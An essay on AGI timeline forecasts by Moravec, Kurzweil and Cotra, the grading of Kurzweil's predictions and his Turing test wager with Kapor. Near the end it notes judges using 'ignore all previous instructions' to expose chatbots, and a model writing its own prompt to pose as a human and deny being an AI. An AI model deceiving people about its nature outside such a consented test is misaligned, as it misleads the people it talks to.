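The evidence for this is a correlation, and much of it comes from robot vision, where extra speed obviously helps. But Moravec's prediction about how machines would be trained has held up well. He expected big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to learn from huge sets of examples. The makers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines, much as AI companies now do with language models.

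### How Kurzweil got from a fifty-year range to 2029

In *Passing the Turing Test*, part of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Kurzweil began with a range of dates for when a computer would pass the test. He expected reports of disputed passes in the first decade of the 2000s, followed by decades of controversy. He placed a pass that no reasonable expert would question "sometime between 2020 and 2070". That pass would require advanced understanding of language, a vast store of common sense and subtle decision-making. He added that his forecast might be no more accurate than Turing's.

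In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil replaced the fifty-year range with one year, 2029. His main argument was about hardware, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) sets out the full calculation. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which is 200 times Moravec's figure and would take between seven and eight more doublings of computing power to reach.

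The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, an article on Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts, reported that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2020 to 2025, but it mistakenly put the brain at 20 billion calculations per second, a millionth of the figure in his essay. An error that large changes the date, because it equals about twenty doublings of computing power. Desktop computers would have passed 20 billion calculations per second within a few years.

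Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century on a logarithmic chart and found that the line curved upwards rather than staying straight. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. Better tools help people make the next generation of tools, so progress accelerates. He applied the law to biological evolution as well as technology. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but he expected a new method to take over each time, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes.

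The mathematical version has three quantities: computing power per dollar (V), knowledge of how to build computers (W), and spending on computing (N). Kurzweil assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to all the computing that people pay for, so dW/dt = bNV. If spending is constant, these equations give ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, as e^(ct), the solution is

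W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)],

an exponential inside another exponential, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. (Kurzweil made a slip in the algebra and ended with a constant raised to the power of t², which grows more slowly. The curve he fitted to his data does have the double form.) The model has no diminishing returns. Each addition to knowledge improves computers by the same amount, however many of the easy improvements engineers have already made.

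The fitted curve for calculations per second per $1,000 was

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The calculation gives about 2.5 × 10^9 in 2000 and reaches 2 × 10^16 late in 2023. Kurzweil listed 2023 among his results, although elsewhere in the same essay he predicted that personal computers would match the brain "by around 2020".

Kurzweil therefore expected hardware to match the brain's computing power between 2020 and 2023, and he allowed the years up to 2029 for software. He agreed that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expected to get the software by reverse engineering the brain. As evidence that this was feasible, he cited exponential improvements in scanners and a working program, based on studies of the auditory system, that located and identified sounds. He also argued that the brain's basic design must be fairly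 compact, because the human genome holds only about 100 million bytes once its repetitions are removed. He thought that by the 2020s scientists could map every relevant detail of the brain and recreate it in a computer.

None of this produces the year 2029. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed the argument of Kurzweil's 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). It found that he argued software would develop fast "in some sense" but never measured its progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so the six to nine years he allowed after parity were his own choice. The hardware calculation supports the early end of his 1990 range, but it gives no reason to drop 2070 from the late end, because the late dates were for the case where the software proved difficult.

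In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 and 2045. He reported that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, and concluded that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

### The separate calculation behind 2045

The 2045 date has nothing to do with when one machine matches one brain. It compares all the computing power that people make in a year with all the human brains alive. AI Impacts reconstructed the steps from the 2005 book:

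1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will then be spending about $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 on its own, and a year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

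Kurzweil put the singularity at the last step because he thought that matching humanity's computing power every year, as he projected for the early 2030s, would not be a profound enough change. AI Impacts could not see why the threshold should be a billion, or why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive too. A threshold of a thousand or a million would have given an earlier year by the same reasoning.

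The dates also require growth to speed up enormously. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings. To fit them into the roughly thirteen years between the early 2030s and 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil gave the actual doubling time as about sixteen months. At that rate, 30 doublings take 40 years, and computing power reaches 10^26 in the early 2070s. He could reply that superhuman AI will design better computers much faster than people do. That may well be true, but 2045 would then depend on a guess about how much faster, which can't be estimated from the historical curve.

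Kurzweil's date of 2045 has stayed the same while the size of the change he expects by then has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as predicting that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. His 2024 book gives the figure as "many millions-fold". The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but if the year came strictly from the calculation, a threshold hundreds of times lower should have given a date several years earlier.

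### Did the curve hold?

*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* found Kurzweil's many logarithmic charts a useful lesson for anyone not used to thinking about exponential change, but accused him of cherry-picking data to fit his law, since plenty of technologies had not followed the pattern. The New York Review of Books, reviewing his 1999 book, noted that he had invented the laws he cited to show that something would replace silicon chips. He had good evidence that new methods had kept the trend going several times before, but that did not mean one always would.

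Data from the years since 2001 test Kurzweil's curve better than the charts he chose, because he could not select those data in advance. Between 2005 and 2023 his fitted curve rises about 220,000-fold. By his own later account, the real increase was about 11,200-fold, or a doubling every sixteen months. Growth was still fast, and critics who expected the exponential trend to end with conventional chips were wrong. But the growth was ordinary exponential growth, without the continued acceleration that gave his law its name. Kurzweil had fitted his curve just after a decade of unusually fast improvement.

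Kurzweil's recent figures put hardware parity years behind his schedule. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the 2024 book, he says that a dollar buys half a trillion calculations per second. At that rate, $1,000 buys 5 × 10^14, a fortieth of his 2001 estimate for the brain, or nearer a twentieth after allowing for inflation. If the amount doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy enough to match the brain around 2030. If he still allowed six to nine more years for software, he would expect AGI in the second half of the 2030s. Moravec's hardware prediction, based on a lower estimate for the brain, has been more accurate. On Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 already bought more than Moravec's 10^14 by 2024, within the decade he had predicted, although there were no humanlike robots.

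However, AI developers have not waited for a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000. Kurzweil notes that a single virtual machine rented from Google in 2023 could perform about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second, over a thousand times his estimate for the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil had both treated cheap personal hardware as the milestone. Moravec's argument about the twenty-million-dollar machine assumed that it would do the work of one person. A company that serves millions of customers with copies of one model can justify spending far more, so the price of one brain's worth of computing was the wrong milestone.

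The other main objection was that better hardware would not give researchers the ideas they needed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought nobody had "more than the faintest idea" how to reverse engineer the brain by 2029. Rennie complained that Kurzweil simply expected the obstacles to disappear as technology accelerated. The experts were right about the brain, since scientists still have nothing like the complete working copy that Kurzweil described. But the delay mattered much less than they expected, because the systems behind recent progress learn from huge amounts of text and other data, and their designers did not need a map of the brain.

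Kurzweil replies in his 2024 book that the essential idea was old but lacked the necessary hardware. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him that stacking many layers of such networks would overcome its limits. Rosenblatt had not tried it, and he died in 1971. Networks with many layers needed more data and computing power than anyone could afford until the mid-2010s, by which time a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing as in 1969. This supports Moravec's view that AI stalled for lack of power. It is weaker support for predicting dates, because nobody could have told from the hardware curve in 1999 how many more ideas researchers would need or how long they would take to find them.

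### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the missing ideas as a number. In a 2020 draft report usually called Bio Anchors, she estimated when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because this definition is based on impact, her dates are not exactly dates for AGI, though people generally treat them that way.

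Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much computing it takes to run a mind. Cotra asked how much it takes to train one. She measured it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10^23. Her model compares two quantities:

- **The requirement** is the number of operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She gave a probability to each possible number.
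- **The supply** is the largest training run that anyone would pay for in a given year. It is the money spent, multiplied by the operations a dollar buys, multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since 2020.

In the model, the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the supply of computing power has reached the required amount by then. The model therefore produces a probability distribution over years rather than the single date that older calculations gave.

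Nobody knew how much computing power training would require, so Cotra made several estimates from biology, called "anchors", and took a weighted average. The most important ones started from the computing power of the human brain, adjusted for her guess that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient. She then varied how far ahead the system had to plan. Training takes comparatively little computing if the system can learn from tasks that last seconds, but many orders of magnitude more if each task lasts months or years. The most extreme anchor counted all the computing done by every animal nervous system during evolution, on the reasoning that evolution eventually produced human intelligence.

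The model's median was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra brought her own median forward to about 2040, and said most of the change came from further thought and conversation, not from events. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky called predicting AGI dates from biology a trick that never works. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the other. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He cited Moravec's prediction of 2010 as one of the trick's failures.

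Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make Cotra's requirement obsolete. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, distinguishes gradual improvement in algorithms, which Cotra had included, from paradigm shifts, which she had not. Such a shift could make AI much easier to build within a few years. Yudkowsky concluded that her median was too late, because if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He declined to give a median year of his own.

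A rough estimate with clear assumptions is arguably still better than none, because other people can find the mistake and correct it, as they eventually did with Cotra's model.

### Which number was wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander re-examined Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). By then most forecasters he took seriously expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the model had given AGI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving by their median date. He used a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which compared Davidson's version of the model with measurements from the research group Epoch AI.

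Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would become cheaper. They ignored the lengthening of training runs, but their bigger mistake was to expect algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year. Efficiency actually improved by about 200 per cent a year, which means it tripled annually. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three broadly similar estimates, in which the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, though one of them is only a guess by Dario Amodei.

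Under the old assumptions, growth in hardware, spending and algorithms together increased the effective computing power available for training 3.6-fold a year. The real figure was 10.7-fold, and about three quarters of the difference, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithms. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI in the model at roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. The full models have different medians because they let growth rates change and allow for a wide range of requirements, but the same correction has a similar effect on them. With Epoch's numbers, Crox got 2030 from Davidson's model.

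Cotra had warned readers that, of her four main inputs, she had spent "the least time" on this number. She relied mostly on one study, which measured how much less computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a broad ability. That adjustment increased her error, but even the study's rate was far below threefold. According to Alexander, later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

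Two critics had come close to finding the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model really depended on one or two inputs. He worried mostly about Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that she had used a single value for each key growth rate instead of a range. A range for algorithmic progress would have made the model's forecast much more uncertain, with a larger chance of early dates.

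Alexander therefore thought the method had done rather well, since correcting one or two inputs produced a date that looks sensible now. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, rejected this defence. A chain of five rough guesses can still give a useful answer if each is wrong by a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel and the typical combined error is only about fivefold. But the chain is worthless if one guess has no connection with reality. The reply's main example was the evolution anchor, over 90 per cent of which is computation by nematode worms. Alexander had answered that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave the sensible ones in the middle. The reply compared this to an economist's forecast that balances a small chance of the Second Coming against a small chance of generous aliens, which nobody should trust even if the average looks reasonable.

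They also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky's paradigm shift had happened. Alexander thought it hadn't, because progress had continued to follow computing power fairly smoothly. The reply cited test-time compute, which means giving a model longer to reason before it answers. Earlier generations of GPT had each taken about a hundred times as much computing to train as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, so some of its improvement must have come from elsewhere. A commenter objected that extra reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. Test-time compute looks like an important change that Cotra's model left out, but it doesn't seem to have made her measure of progress useless, as Yudkowsky had expected a paradigm shift to do.

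Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, and right for at least part of the reason he gave. But his prediction was easier to make, because "sooner than 2050" covers many possible years and Cotra had to put a probability on each of them. Alexander reached a more favourable verdict by comparing the corrected model with what forecasters now expect, but many of them have looked at the same trends, which weakens the comparison. Only the arrival of AGI, or its failure to arrive, can test the new date of 2030.

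Another comment under the LessWrong reply suggested that the original date had a social cause. The commenter wrote that an institution can always commission a long report full of equations and get a conclusion that "doesn't shock the bureaucracy". This is hard to disprove. Cotra knew of only two systematic studies of algorithmic progress, which limited her freedom to choose a convenient figure for that input. She had more freedom with the other inputs, and her 2022 revision changed several of them and moved her median by ten years.

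A further objection appeared only after Alexander's article. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), questioned how Cotra had decided that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. She had compared other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they contained almost no information about the state of AI in 2020. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked, "did we all just miss this?" The mistake is serious in principle but has little effect on the forecast, because at 10.7-fold growth a year, removing the entire penalty would bring the date forward by about two and a half years.

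## How accurate Kurzweil has been, and how his 2029 date will be judged

Kurzweil himself chose to allow six to nine years for software, so the case for trusting 2029 rests partly on how his other predictions turned out. He judged that 86 per cent of them came true, and his admirers often repeat that figure. Other people who graded his predictions have arrived at figures between 7 and 42 per cent.

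### The gradings

Most grading of Kurzweil's predictions concerns *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the 1999 book in which he described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to check. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil answered that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. By his own count, which IEEE Spectrum published, 89 were "entirely correct", 13 were "essentially correct" because they would come true within a few years, 3 were partly correct, 2 were about ten years off, and 1 was wrong, though he said that one was tongue in cheek. The "entirely" and "essentially" correct predictions together make 102 out of 108, or 94 per cent.

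Later in 2010 Kurzweil published a full report on his predictions for 2009, which he now counted as 147. He judged 115 of them correct and 12 essentially correct, a total of 127, or 86 per cent. His score for the same book had fallen by eight points in a year. If he kept his earlier verdicts, only 25 of the 39 added predictions were hits.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 separate claims and asked volunteers to mark each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One group of nine marked 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a website where people earned points for good deeds, marked 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Armstrong had also graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some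 extent. He concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 predictions for 2019. The 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements, half of them plainly "false". They were unanimous on only five predictions, all of them false and all about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing sense of touch.

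The lowest score, 7 per cent accurate, comes from a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, the one on Wikipedia. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list in support of the 86 per cent figure, and a blogger checked it as it stood at the time.

| Grading | Predictions | Graders | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Himself | 94% | 6% at most |
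| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Himself | 86% | 14% at most |
| Armstrong, first group | 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Armstrong, second group | 172 for 2009 | Volunteers earning points | 30% | 57% |
| Repeat in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% |
| Check of Wikipedia's list | Various years | One blogger | 7% | Not given |

Kurzweil knew what he had meant by each prediction, but he had a reputation to protect. The volunteers had less at stake, though they couldn't be experts on 172 subjects. Commenters on Armstrong's results suggested that some volunteers might not know how far the latest technology had got, and pointed out that misunderstandings hurt the forecaster, because a garbled prediction is more likely to come out false than true. These objections are fair but probably don't explain most of the gap. Armstrong's two groups differed by 12 points,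 which roughly indicates how much the score depends on the grader, while Kurzweil's 86 per cent is 44 points above the more generous group's figure.

### How one prediction can be both right and wrong

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's assessors marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence scores 50 per cent if it is counted as two predictions, but nothing, or perhaps partial credit, if it is counted as one. The second half was also much easier to predict, since expecting ordinary local roads in 2009 didn't require a theory of accelerating technology.

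Splitting can also lower his score. When a technology doesn't arrive, every sentence about what people will do with it is wrong too. Kurzweil's mistake about virtual presence made at least five of his predictions for 2019 wrong, and a grader who counted them as a single mistake would have given him a slightly better score.

Vague wording gives the grader even more freedom. At the TED conference in 2005 Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Read literally, this was false. He meant that small devices would take over much of what computers did, which was true, but Rennie pointed out in IEEE Spectrum that it was already true in 2005, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. More broadly, Rennie complained that Kurzweil defended some predictions by their exact wording and others by stretching ordinary words. For example, Kurzweil stood by his forecast of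 displays built into eyeglasses because a few existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common. He also insisted that three-dimensional chips had become common, as he had predicted, though a 2008 market survey expected them to have only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015 and about 6 per cent of the rest of the chip market.

Kurzweil's prediction about phone translation shows how lateness can affect a grade. He predicted that by 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software to talk by phone. He later defended the prediction by citing smartphone apps released at the end of that year, but conceded that one could quibble about "common". A strict grader would mark the prediction false, but one who allowed ten extra years might well mark it true, since a later commenter on Armstrong's results thought translation apps had become usable in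 ordinary conversation only in the few years before 2020.

Events unrelated to Kurzweil's theory can also change his score. He predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. The technology had been good enough for years, but both predictions were false in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

Some of his correct predictions were less original than they look now. In 1990 he predicted portable, wireless computers that would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. Only about 2 million people had internet access that year, compared with 124 million by 2000. The prediction was good, but by 1987 the French government had already given telephone subscribers almost three million Minitel terminals, which they were using to look up numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers.

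None of the gradings compares Kurzweil's predictions with anyone else's from 1999 about the same things, so it's hard to know what a good score would be. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because the predictions were often quite specific. One commenter had read the book at school and marked in the margins which predictions he agreed with, and he offered to look for his copy. Another commenter pointed out that agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it. Still, even one reader's notes from the time would be a better baseline than chance.

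### Is he right but late?

A common defence of Kurzweil is that he gets the technology right and the date wrong. Some of his readers have said that the 2009 he predicted looked a lot like the real 2019. This could mean that he is always about ten years early, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Either rule moves his 2009 predictions, made in 1999, to 2019. For AGI, a ten-year delay moves 2029 to 2039, while doubling the thirty years from 1999 moves it to 2059.

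The evidence for either rule is thin. Most of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they come true, so his score should rise over time even if he had no insight into dates. A fair test would need the delays to be similar across predictions, and they don't seem to be. Computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, which he expected by 2019, were still not in prospect in 2020, while speech recognition and live captioning were only slightly late. According to a commenter under Armstrong's results, Kurzweil also predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the best human chess player in 1998. Deep Blue did it in 1997. Another commenter had noticed while grading the earlier predictions that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software.

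That pattern is mildly encouraging for 2029, because AGI is mostly a matter of software. Many of his failed predictions were also about how quickly people would adopt a product, such as computers in earrings or a dozen networked devices on every person, whereas AGI could exist in one laboratory before anybody bought it. But his predictions all came from the same belief in accelerating progress, and those that failed were usually too early. Someone in 1999 who knew how the next twenty years would go would have had good reason to choose a later date for AGI than his.

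Kurzweil's record is now much less useful for judging how likely AGI is by 2029. The abilities of AI systems three years before the deadline are better evidence than the accuracy of his earlier predictions, so the 24 per cent that came true for 2019 shouldn't be used as the chance of AGI by 2029. His record is still a good reason not to let him decide whether his 2029 prediction came true, and in 2002 he agreed to let other people decide.

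### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation. The stakes are $20,000 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

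Kapor argued that a judge can ask about anything in human experience, and that people learn most of what they know by living in a body, with senses and emotions. He could imagine a computer winning a quiz show by recalling facts, but found it hard to imagine one impersonating a person without a person's experiences. Kurzweil relied on his forecasts of hardware and brain scanning, and expected a machine that understood language to pick up human knowledge by reading.

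Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure:

1. Kurzweil and Kapor each take or fill one place on a committee and agree on a third member. The committee chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know.
2. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each of the foils, for two hours each. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all.
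3. Each judge labels every candidate human or machine. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The computer must succeed at both the labelling and the ranking before the end of 2029. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories. The foils must be people of the kind that existed in 2001, without implants, genetic enhancement or help from AI. A session consists of at least three such trials. The rules don't specify how many the computer has to win, so the committee will have to decide.

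The ranking makes the test harder than it looks, because even a computer that imitated people perfectly could easily fail a single trial. If the judges could only guess, it would come in the top two of the four candidates about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. The number of trials it has to win could therefore decide the bet.

Kurzweil has already rejected one claim that a machine had passed the Turing test. In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language, had passed by fooling a third of the judges in five-minute chats. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the organisers had treated Turing's forecast of a 30 per cent success rate as a pass mark. Kurzweil chatted with the program and "was not impressed", according to The Verge's *Ray Kurzweil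 and others say Turing Test not passed*. Accepting the result would have suited him, so this counts in his favour. The episode also resembles what he forecast in 1990, that disputed reports of a pass would come well before a convincing one, though he had expected the first of them before 2010.

### Turing tests since 2025

Language models have since done far better than Goostman. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added 15-minute games to their five-minute experiments. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. In the longer games, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent. The judges were making some effort to tell human from machine, since they took ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, for the human only 17 per cent of the time.

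An experiment in Finland used even longer games, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered a prediction that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human, 16 chose the model, and 3 were undecided.

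Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, but the model had written most of it. They cited it in 23 rounds and were right in only two.

| Test | System | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, 14 minutes on average | 36 of 37 judges identified it |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | Taken for the human in 73% of games |
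| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | Taken for the human in 59% of games |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 17 judges right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's wager | Any computer | 2 hours with each candidate | Must fool two of three judges and match two of three foils |

Temtsin and colleagues attribute other researchers' positive results to short time limits. In their own games, however, the length of a conversation didn't significantly predict whether the judge was right, although with only one mistake in 37 games, there was little to predict. The choice of model and its instructions seem at least as important as the time limit. Temtsin and colleagues used an older model and told it to answer formally, in no more than two sentences. Jones and Bergen told theirs to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and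 used slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 passed for the human in only 36 per cent of five-minute games.

Temtsin and colleagues included a comparison that the other experiments lack. Turing first described a game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and he proposed to judge the machine by whether it fooled people as often as the man did. When Temtsin and colleagues ran that game, judges correctly identified the woman in 16 of 37 games. Judges therefore did about as well as if they had guessed, which suggests that the 50 per cent mark in most recent experiments is a reasonable substitute for Turing's standard.

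All these tests were easier for the machine than the wager will be. Jones and Bergen's judges divided 15 minutes between two conversations, while a judge in the wager will have two hours for each one, about sixteen times as long. In the Finnish games, every participant had to answer someone else's questions while judging, and the average judge asked only about five questions. The software also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue. There were only 36 games, so the result doesn't rule out that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

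The judges would probably also be different. Jones and Bergen recruited students and paid online participants, whereas a committee that includes Kapor or his nominee will presumably want people who know how to question a language model. In the five-minute games, the judges who did best typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Experts would probably try both tactics early, and they would have two hours to think of others. Jones and Bergen leave expert judges and tests of an hour or more to future work, and *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) proposes longer tests with experts and strong incentives for both judges and human respondents.

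The evidence for Kapor's argument about experience is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot a machine, probably because the models had read so much about such experiences. In Finland, questions about memories, tastes and feelings helped judges slightly. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier study that supports Kapor better, in which a language model knew the facts and slang of rock climbing but could not talk convincingly to climbers about fear or the discipline of training. Kapor was wrong about casual conversation, but he may still be right about a two-hour conversation with someone who knows the subject.

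### The odds on the wager

The wager is still open, and the Long Now Foundation's rules provide for a final session in 2029. Forecasters mostly favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) posed the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on Metaculus, a site that combines people's probability estimates. In October 2025 the combined forecast of 525 people put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85 per cent.

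Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less sure. Its market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 per cent in July 2025. That November, the Manifold page *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed two similar markets at 52 and 55 per cent. All these figures are over a year old and predate the 15-minute and Finnish results, which would probably have raised them.

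On a separate Metaculus question about when an AI would first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test, the median forecast was May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033. That implies only a little more than an even chance by the end of 2029, well below the site's 85 per cent for the wager. Different people answered the two questions and the tests aren't identical, but the wager's test is also long and adversarial. So 85 per cent looks somewhat high for late 2025, unless forecasters expected the committee to be lenient.

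Some of the doubt concerns whether anyone will enter a suitable machine. In *AGI When?*, a discussion on another market, one trader argued that no company will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules. The trader also thought either man might concede without a test, Kapor because he was convinced that AI could pass, or Kurzweil because nobody had built a machine that would attempt it.

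The first part of that argument now looks weak. Segersven and Henttonen did no special training. They asked the model to write instructions for passing, and it wrote a prompt with instructions to be a Finn between 18 and 35, forget details, avoid lists and deny being an AI. Keeping this up for two hours against a trained judge is harder, but it doesn't obviously require a company to build a dishonest model from scratch.

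### Passing the test and reaching AGI

Kurzweil's prediction about AGI is separate from his bet and has a different standard. In June 2024, Gary Marcus inferred from an interview with Kurzweil that Kurzweil had moved his date back, perhaps to 2032. Marcus (2024) published the correction Kurzweil e-mailed him: "I have not revised and not redefined my prediction of AGI". Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and still expected it by 2029. In the interview, he had meant only that AI might take longer to write as well as the best human poets.

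A computer could win the bet without meeting that definition. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Only about 12 per cent of the judges' games in his experiments involved questions of knowledge or reasoning, and judges were often right when they picked the witness who didn't know something as human. A model has to hide much of what it can do to pass, which makes the test an odd way to demonstrate general intelligence.

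Conversely, an AI might do every cognitive task an educated person can and still fail to imitate one for two hours, just as a competent foreigner may fail to pass for a local. Someone who took the word "any" literally could reply that imitation is itself a cognitive task, but plenty of educated people would fail at imitation too.

Andrew Ng is among those who want a different test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) called AGI "a term of hype" and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" because he thought the traditional Turing test could not reliably detect AGI. The wager's rules allow changes to the test if both bettors agree that it is unfair or no longer fits Turing's intention, but replacing it completely would amount to a new bet.

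### Marcus's challenge to Musk

Marcus had earlier tried to arrange a bet on 2029 with a more practical standard. When Elon Musk forecast in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake and that other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk had not replied when the article appeared.

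Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had drawn up five tasks, and an AI would have to manage at least three of them to count as AGI:

- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
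- Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

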